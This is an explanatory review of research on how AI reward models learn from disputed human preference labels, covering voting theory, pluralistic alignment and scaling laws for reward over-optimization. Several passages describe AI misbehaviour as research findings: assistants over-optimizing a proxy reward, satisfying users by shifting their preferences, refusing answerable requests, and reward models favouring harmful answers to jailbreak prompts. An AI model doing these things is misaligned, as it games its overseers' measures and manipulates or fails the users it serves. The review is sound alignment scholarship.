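The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the prompts by combining a safety prompt that had produced unhelpful responses with another request, so that a good answer had to serve both purposes. They kept the rewritten prompts that the assistant answered acceptably only some of the time, and trained it on the pairs of responses with the largest contrast.

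| Training method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Two strongest alternatives | 94.0–95.0% | 69.1–70.1% |
| Rewritten prompts | 96.5% | 79.1% |

This is good evidence that much of the trade-off came from the training data. If the safety examples are mostly curt refusals, an assistant can learn that safe answers are unhelpful. Changing the examples can correct this without anyone having to decide how much safety to give up.

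Huang and colleagues go further and say that their method breaks the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but their tests can't establish this. They measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on a separate set of general instructions. An assistant can do well on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the rest. It never has to balance the two goals in a single answer, as it would if a worried user asked about the maximum dose of a medicine.

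The rewritten prompts also contain different questions from the originals. Larger samples may not have produced better responses because of the original prompts, as the researchers believe, or because the model that answered them was fairly small. A more capable model might have found a safe and helpful reply to the same prompts. Repeating the sampling experiment with a stronger model would help distinguish between these explanations.

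For some requests, no such reply exists. If a user asks for a senator's home address, an assistant can decline and suggest writing to the senator's office, which is better than a bare refusal. But it can't both reveal the address and keep it private, and a user who wants the address will still be dissatisfied.

Lee and colleagues' own method illustrates that better options don't remove the need to choose between them. They trained one assistant to follow weights stated in the prompt, then asked it which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The equal-weight response is arguably better than the other two, but someone still has to choose the weights.

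The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. Lee and colleagues' method moved this front outwards, so the assistant could be more helpful at the same level of harmlessness. But when two responses on the front have different scores, each is better than the other on at least one criterion. As assistants stop producing plainly inferior answers, a larger share of the remaining comparisons may involve such trade-offs. That could be one reason the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed less often when both came from the same fully trained model, although small differences in quality would have the same effect.

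## Training experiments on what reward models learn from disputed labels

Suppose four annotators split three to one over a preference pair. If a developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on all four votes, the target probability is 75 percent, a reward margin of about 1.1, but if the developer keeps only the majority label, the target is 100 percent, which no finite margin can reach. Either way, the reward model must also score pairs that nobody has voted on, so it needs to learn which kinds of pairs divide people. Standard reward models mostly fail to learn this, and models designed to do so are only modestly better.

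### Confident scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disputed pairs they had sorted by cause. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, and tested both on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

A reward model's confidence on a test pair is the probability it gives to the response it scores higher. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels averaged 79 percent confidence when annotators agreed on a winner and 66 percent when most of them called a tie. Training on every label lowered these averages to 67 and 58 percent, so the model became less confident on both kinds of pairs.

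Neither version was noticeably less confident on divided pairs. The problem is clearest in a related model that predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most saw a tie. When annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to that of a clear win than a tie. One plausible reason is that tied responses tend to resemble each other, while divisive ones differ in obvious ways, such as length, that a reward model has learned to score confidently.

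Replacing human annotators with an AI judge does not solve this problem. A language model judge picked a winner on 73 percent of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, 43 percent of the ties and 76 percent of the pairs where annotators were most sharply divided.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of reward models trained on majority labels and on vote shares. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. After training on MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.295 on the PPE human votes, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50 percent. The vote-share model scored 0.236. But the majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench, at 75.9 percent against 71.7 percent, so a developer who checked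 only that benchmark would have chosen it.

### Predicting a spread as well as an average

Small reward margins clearly did not identify divisive pairs when Zhang and colleagues tested them as a warning sign for developers. The test used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and the margins from their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The shortfall below 0.5 may be chance, because the test sets probably contained only about 55 to 75 sharply divided pairs each.

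The researchers then trained a *distributional* reward model, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response instead of a single score. The difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the annotators' labels.

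Two pairs of responses can both have a mean score difference of zero, while the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5 in one pair and 2 in the other.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| Slight preference, either way | 31% | 35% |
| Significant preference, either way | Under 1% | 45% |

The distributional model can distinguish a pair of answers that people find about equally good from a pair on which people have strong but opposite preferences. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

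On MultiPref, this raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, the best detector was a variant that predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s. It raised AUROC from 0.489 to 0.648 but lost about two points of accuracy. About a third of the time, even the better detector ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models of other subjective ratings, which distinguish poorly between moderate and high disagreement.

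A weak detector can still help find the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, by divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge favored compliance in all 21.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it is a poor fit for scores from annotators split into two opposed camps. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model can predict several peaks. It did so for 63 percent of responses that received both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 38 percent of those on which annotators' scores differed by at most one point.

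A model that predicts spread cannot learn the scale from records of which response won, because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues set the scale with labels of preference strength and fixed cut-offs. Fang and colleagues add two rough quality labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and a response clears the low bar 84 percent of the time and the high bar 16 percent of the time, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

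One version of this method, trained on MultiPref, scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench, almost nine points above the ordinary vote-share model. On the PPE human votes it scored 58.2 percent, about a point below the ordinary model. The quality labels came from an AI judge, so the RewardBench gain may reflect information from that judge more than better modeling of disagreement. Training the ordinary model on the same extra labels would help settle this.

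### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants rarely noticed swapped choices, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the training labels at random, left the test labels unchanged, and trained two kinds of model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

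The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent, but remained above 61 percent. It fell to chance only at 50 percent, when the labels contained no information. The average reward margin shrank much faster. According to a curve that Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved with 16.3 percent of labels flipped for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one.

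Smaller margins are partly what the Bradley-Terry model ought to produce. If a share *p* of annotators prefer response A and a share *e* of all labels are flipped, the share of labels that favor A becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as *e* is below one half, the same response keeps its majority, so an ideal model would still pick the same winner. But when a quarter of the labels are flipped, a 60 percent majority shrinks to 55 percent, and the matching margin falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The correct margin for close pairs therefore halves at about 25 percent corruption, which is between Wu's two results, while the margin for clearer pairs halves at a lower corruption rate. Margins that shrink in this way accurately reflect the lower reliability of the labels.

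Other changes did more harm. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its preferred response on 20 percent of test pairs, although many of these changes cancelled out and so did not affect its overall accuracy. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

The flips add to errors already in the data, which Wu estimates at 10 to 15 percent. That estimate may be too low. If each comparison had one right answer, and Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers erred independently and at the same rate, their 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 24 percent.

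Wu also reversed 30 percent of the labels, chosen by the size of their margins. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact and changed the smaller model's verdict on 23 percent of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed its verdict on 40 percent.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs drive most of the learning. In Bradley-Terry training, each pair shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives the rejected response. This probability is 50 percent when the two responses score equally but only 5 percent when the chosen response leads by 3, so once a model has learned the obvious distinctions, most of the remaining learning comes from close pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because a clear pair with a reversed label has a probability of 95 percent and so shifts the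 scores most. Perhaps the model can still learn the obvious distinctions from many of the untouched pairs, but the finer ones from only a few.

The result also suggests that the close pairs were not evenly disputed. If annotators had been choosing at random, reversing their labels would have made no difference, because the reversed labels would also have been random. The labels must have contained information about which response people preferred. A pair that a reward model rates as close therefore does not necessarily divide people, which fits the low AUROC scores above.

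### Why accuracy hides these changes

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. The margin's size also matters when training an assistant by reinforcement learning, because a much higher score reinforces a response more strongly than a slightly higher one.

Suppose two reward models score the same three pairs of responses, and a positive margin means the model favors the response people prefer. Each model gets two pairs right, for an accuracy of 67 percent. An assistant that starts out equally likely to give either response is then fully trained against each model, with a penalty of strength 1 for drifting from its starting point. Its final chance of giving the preferred response is the logistic function of the margin, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

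| Pair | Model 1 margin | Preferred response given | Model 2 margin | Preferred response given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | 88% | +0.2 | 55% |
| Second | +1.5 | 82% | +0.1 | 52% |
| Third | −0.2 | 45% | −3.0 | 5% |
| Average | | 72% | | 37% |

Model 1 has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong, and Model 2 has the opposite pattern. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rate them equally.

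The overall scale of the margins matters less. If every margin halves, a developer can halve the penalty and get the same assistant. Changing the penalty can't fix Model 2, because its errors are large compared with its correct judgments. But scale does affect training speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives an assistant's responses nearly equal scores, training improves them slowly, so an assistant can improve more slowly with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

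### Random flips and stable tastes

Wu's random flips imitate noise because every pair has the same chance of being flipped, whoever judged it. Stable differences between people follow a pattern. If 30 percent of annotators share Ben's taste for warm replies, their labels differ from the majority's only when one reply is warm and the other is blunt, and they always favor the warm one.

On those pairs, a reward model trained on anonymous labels will learn the same margin as if someone had flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. Following the majority corrects errors when the minority labels are random flips, but when they come from Ben's group, it gives 30 percent of people the reply they like less. So the small loss of accuracy at 30 percent corruption is not evidence that developers can safely ignore a minority of that size.

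Flipping the close pairs resembles stable differences between annotators a little more closely, because it concentrates the changes on one kind of pair, but the changes still don't depend on who the annotator is. A better test would train the reward model on labels from two groups with known tastes, vary the proportion of labels from each group, and measure the model's accuracy for each group separately.

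### Vote shares, graded labels and adjusted margins

Some newer methods are meant to preserve more of the information in people's judgments without collecting many labels for every pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to output the probability that a response would win a vote. One version was trained on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and another on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The second version received a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the judge's probability and *y* is 1 if the vote went to that response and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of votes go to the response, an output of 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.21 per vote on average, while an output of 1 lowers it by 0.30. The judge therefore gets the highest average reward by outputting the true share, even with only one vote per pair.

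In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns the margin at which each level begins, so the developer does not have to choose the cut-offs.

An earlier paper, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), collected ten votes from a language model on each pair and changed the training loss to require a wider margin the more the votes agreed. A unanimous vote added 1 to the required margin, a seven-to-three vote added 0.4, and an even split added nothing.

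| Method | Labels per training pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, more votes | 10 | Typical error in the vote share falls from 34 to 31 points |
| Li and colleagues, more pairs | 1 | Typical error falls from 34 to 28 points |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 1 graded label | Errors on RewardBench fall from 433 to 282 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 human label and 10 synthetic votes | Correlation with estimated vote shares rises from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers |
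| Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 5 | AUROC for divided pairs rises by about 0.16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, covering more pairs is better than collecting more votes on each. But their two versions also used different training methods, which could explain part of the difference. Developers also still need several votes per pair to check the predictions, as in the test set, which had ten.

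Rescaling the original judge's confidence by a single number achieved much of the improvement without retraining, reducing the typical error from 34 to 29 points. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found the same pattern in severity ratings of cyberbullying comments, where training on the full distribution of labels improved the Brier score by only about 0.009 over a rescaled model trained on single labels.

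In Li and colleagues' main experiment, a Gemini model playing different personas cast the votes, so the judges learned how simulated people disagree. On a separate test with three human annotators per pair, one of the judges matched the majority 73 percent of the time. That test did not measure whether the judge's probabilities matched the human vote shares.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model was wrong, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy doesn't measure this kind of improvement, but some of it may only reflect a change of units, because their training method includes a penalty that keeps the whole scale small. Comparing each model's margins when it is wrong with its margins when it is right would show how much of the gain is real. Graded labels also don't measure disagreement, since Ana and Ben could choose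 opposite replies and both mark their choice "significantly better". The comparison used HelpSteer2's filtered labels, which leave out many disputed pairs.

The evidence for adjusted margins is weaker. The gain in the table rests on 106 pairs, so it could be due to chance, and the vote shares were three annotators' guesses about how ten people would choose.

An accurate prediction that people will split 60 to 40 does not explain why they split. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate error from disagreement by discarding any pair in which the preferred response has a lower quality label than the rejected one. This contradiction is probably a mistake if one person supplied both labels, but it could be a real difference of opinion if the labels came from two people.

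## Theory of combining preferences that differ

When people's preferences really differ, a reward model trained on everyone's labels in the ideal case ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, not by any one person's preferences. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks candidates the same way. The response ranked first can lose a majority vote, and another response can be better for people on average.

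### What a shared reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, lapses of attention, the criterion the annotator had in mind and their reading of the prompt, so the term covers all four explanations of disagreement. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score.

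Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Training stops adjusting the score *r*(*y*) of a response *y* when

average predicted chance that *y* beats another response = average observed chance that it does

The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

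Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A over B over C, and 40 percent rank them B over C over A. Everyone chooses consistently, and each pair comes up equally often.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first response | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

A wins a majority against each of the others, but B has the highest average win rate, at (40 + 100) / 2, or 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for A and 20 percent for C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. An assistant trained hard on these scores would give B, although most people prefer A to B.

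This is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose each person values their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0, so that A averages 0.6. B averages 0.94 if A's supporters value it at 0.9, but only 0.46 if they value it at 0.1, and the labels are identical in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

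The winner also depends on which responses people compare. B comes first only because the comparison includes C, which everyone considers worse than B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. If a language model writes five versions of A, five of B and two of C, and people are indifferent between versions of the same response, the versions of A come first. With one more version of C, the versions of B come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such near-duplicates. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure resemblance.

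Cleaning the labels before training can also change the winner. If a developer replaces each vote with the whole population's majority preference, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins, and A comes first. If the majority is instead taken from three randomly chosen annotators per comparison, it prefers A to B about 65 percent of the time, which is not often enough to put A ahead. With five annotators, A wins, so the labeling budget can also determine whose preference prevails.

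Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and annotators who understood this could exploit it. In the example, A would come first if just over a third of its supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B.

### A slight majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For a low-income minority, the information could determine whether they can afford college. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit and 20 percent gain 20 units, including the information produces an average gain of 3.2 units. But if all users label responses according to their own preferences, 80 percent of the labels favor leaving it out.

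A binary label records which response a person prefers, but not how strongly. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, the labels are the same whether the majority or the minority cares more. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also found that the reward model does rank responses by average benefit when the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each response's value. Ordinary noise may come close to meeting this condition, but pluralism often will not, because a taste for warmth raises the value of some responses and lowers that of others.

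Inconsistent choices can even help, because they show which preferences are weak. Suppose each high-income user has a reward margin of only 0.2 against the grant information, and so rejects it 55 percent of the time, while each low-income user has a margin of 5 in its favor and chooses it 99 percent of the time. The information now wins about 56 percent of all votes. But votes show less about differences in strength as preferences get stronger. Someone with a margin of 50 votes almost the same way as someone with a margin of 5, despite having ten times as much at stake.

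More informative questions can recover some of what binary labels lose. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can be enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Conditions that a voting rule should meet

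Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, compares voting rules by the conditions, or axioms, they satisfy. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 as a basic limit. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
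- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

The effect of C in the example shows that Borda violates the second condition. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not rule out methods that measure how much people care.

Real reward models can even violate the first condition. They have to score millions of responses with shared parameters, so adjusting one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues explain a 2024 result showing that models that multiply fixed features of a response by learned weights can, for some populations, score one response higher even though everyone prefers the other. This holds for a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. It can happen when the weights that best fit the many contested comparisons give the wrong order for the unanimous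 one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such models can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when one exists and the model could express it. These proofs show that such failures are possible but don't establish how common they are.

Developers can choose a different rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that approximate Copeland and another majority-based rule, Kemeny. In the three-response example, both rules would put A first. A developer who uses such a loss has at least chosen the voting rule deliberately, but still doesn't know how strongly people hold their preferences.

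### How much average benefit a method can lose

A different approach measures how badly a method can do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that an assistant could achieve to the average utility that it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that the assistant may deliver only half the achievable average utility.

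They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β is the reward margin between a perfect response and a worthless one. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with infinitely many users. Borda's distortion can be higher, but never exceeds the square of this number.

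| β | Chance of choosing perfect over worthless | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. At β = 5, suppose 20 percent of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50. The special response is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but a developer can't identify it from the labels and, with many responses to choose from, would almost certainly pick one of the others.

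*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, instead of using a single score. In the three-response example, it always gives A because A beats both alternatives. If most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would vary its answers among the three.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse once the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. In these cases, most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other responses mainly reflect how they fare against that rare response, but the assistant uses those scores to choose among the other responses. The construction depends on this mismatch, and the researchers leave open how bad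 the distortion can be without it. Developers can reduce the risk by having annotators compare responses that the current assistant produces.

Distortion is a worst-case measure, so it does not predict the loss in an ordinary dataset. It also assumes that one person's utility of 0.5 is worth as much as another's, which no set of choices can establish.

### Worst-off groups and mixed answers

A high average can hide a group that does badly. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer whose goal is to help the worst-off group most would choose the first. That goal requires the developer to name the groups and compare benefits between them. It can also put a small gain for a group that no response would help much ahead of larger gains for everyone else.

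*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing each group's result with the best that any single mix of responses could achieve for that group. Its method can give different answers to different users, and the groups can overlap. The researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

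Serving people differently can remove the need to compromise. If half of users value only A and the other half only B, any fixed mix of the two satisfies half of them on average, while an assistant that recognizes each user's group satisfies everyone. But Brodkey and colleagues also proved that the worst-case guarantee does not improve when group membership reveals nothing about preferences. This seriously limits the use of demographic groups, since demographic information usually did little to improve predictions in the studies described earlier. Groups based on what users say they want may work better.

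Caution can also protect a minority whose members the developer cannot identify. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, without recording which standard each label used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. The rate was 13 percent for a distributional reward model when responses were ranked by the very bottom of each predicted range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, against 68 percent for the standard model. Ranking by the bottom of the range gave the harmlessness labels a partial veto, and it would do the same for any group that strongly dislikes a response, whether or not the group's reasons are good.

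An assistant could instead reproduce the spread of opinion by giving each answer as often as people favor it. This preserves minority answers but satisfies fewer people on average. Suppose 60 percent of users want a blunt reply and 40 percent want a warm one. Always giving the blunt reply satisfies 60 percent of users. Giving the blunt reply 60 percent of the time and the warm one otherwise, without knowing who is asking, satisfies an average of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. Matching the spread makes more sense for simulating a survey, or for creative work in which one user sees many answers.

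### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that an assistant should satisfy people's preferences once developers have measured and combined them properly. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this. He proved that an AI system must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities if the system and each person follow the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. For someone who accepts these premises, the failures of binary labels are a reason to collect better data.

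In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preference satisfaction as the target of alignment, along with the premises behind it. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters rather than an assistant's ultimate goal. Preferences also change over time, sometimes because people have adapted to bad circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an assistant can satisfy people by changing what they want, and that measuring preference satisfaction would not reveal this.

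Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It would try to find out what kind of help the panicking user wants, regardless of what most annotators would choose for themselves. The researchers argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

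The difference matters when what people enjoy differs from what is acceptable. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Counting their votes measures that enjoyment but does not settle whether the model should generate the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case, and that judgments of harm might come from the people most exposed to it.

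A defender of aggregation can reply that people disagree about norms too, so someone still has to combine their views. Even when norms are written down, judges can disagree about how to apply them, as AI judges did with OpenAI's Model Spec. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. Where a system affects only its user, people who disagree can use different systems. Where actual agreement is impossible, developers could follow the norms that people would accept under fair conditions, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes ways to approximate such an agreement with less effort. Separate systems work well for disagreements about tone, but they do not help when an assistant's answer could harm a third party. A developer who has to guess what people would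 agree to also has a great deal of discretion.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to both sides because satisfying even coherent preferences can damage a society, and people with harmful values may endorse those values in a fair negotiation. It proposes a minimum standard that no vote or negotiation can override, with room for different values above it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that such a standard also needs a justification that the people bound by it could reasonably accept.

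Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, question the need to choose a single winner. They distinguish three forms of pluralism:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. It might offer the panicking user a few words of reassurance and a short plan.
- A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective or style on request.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

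This approach fits the Malaysian study, in which most prompts had at least two responses that a majority accepted. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to allow or which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and suggest surveying people and counting an answer as reasonable if enough of them support it. This is also a voting rule, though a less demanding one, because several answers can pass. They also warn that listing every view can create a false balance. And some requests, such as the one for a senator's home address, allow only one outcome.

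Ghafouri and colleagues think all these positions assume, without checking, that the annotator had a preference. Personalizing an assistant to someone's random answers does not respect that person's values. Before combining labels, they would exclude or downweight those that don't reflect a preference and improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences on the spot. They extend the argument to the principles that developers give AI systems. Replacing preferences with norms does not avoid the problem, because people can also judge whether a response follows a norm without having a settled view.

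They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in real training data. They answer the objection that testing every label would cost too much by saying that repeating even a small subset of judgments would help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a good reply, which is that a preference someone forms on the spot still draws on that person's values, so even an unstable label can be evidence about which norms matter. A defender of pluralism can add that counting only consistent answers as real preferences shifts the verdict towards caution, because in Ghafouri and colleagues' own data the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful.

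## How hard to optimize under each explanation

A developer who trains an assistant on a reward model has to decide how hard to optimize the score. If noise causes the disagreement, the developer can collect more labels and then optimize harder. If people's preferences really differ, optimizing a shared score gives each group only part of what it could have had, and more labels don't help. Where people have no preference, optimizing changes the assistant without making it better for anyone.

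### Measuring optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far a developer moves an assistant away from its starting model in order to raise a score. Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to give the same response:

KL = average of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

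The average is over responses from the trained model. Suppose the starting model gives the panicking user a blunt reply half the time and a warm reply half the time. If the trained model gives the warm reply 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it always gives the warm reply, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69.

Best-of-n sampling applies pressure without any further training, by drawing *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is at most

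ln n − (n − 1) / n

which is 0.19 for two responses, 1.20 for eight and 3.17 for 64. Many papers treat this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. In the example with two replies, the divergence can never exceed 0.69, however many responses the developer draws. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice, as with long answers.

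### Why the gain runs out

The classic study of over-optimization is from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human labels to measure true quality, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller reward models. As they optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed

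gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but used far more KL for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model.

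The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so over-optimization can occur even when annotators never disagree. Random errors also can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score equal to true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. The expected true gain is then the gain in the score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

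If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only if there is a different kind of error, such as the reward model overrating responses unlike those in its training data.

More data raised the peak in the 2022 experiments, but the researchers found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL budget, *p* the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of true quality. If quality follows a bell curve, then

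gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The first term comes from the KL budget. A starting model that chooses without regard to quality gives responses of average quality, and the proof shows that moving a KL distance *K* from it raises that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive *t*. Choosing *t* to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), which is about 2.5 standard deviations for best-of-64.

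The second term comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to any one prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the assistant can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

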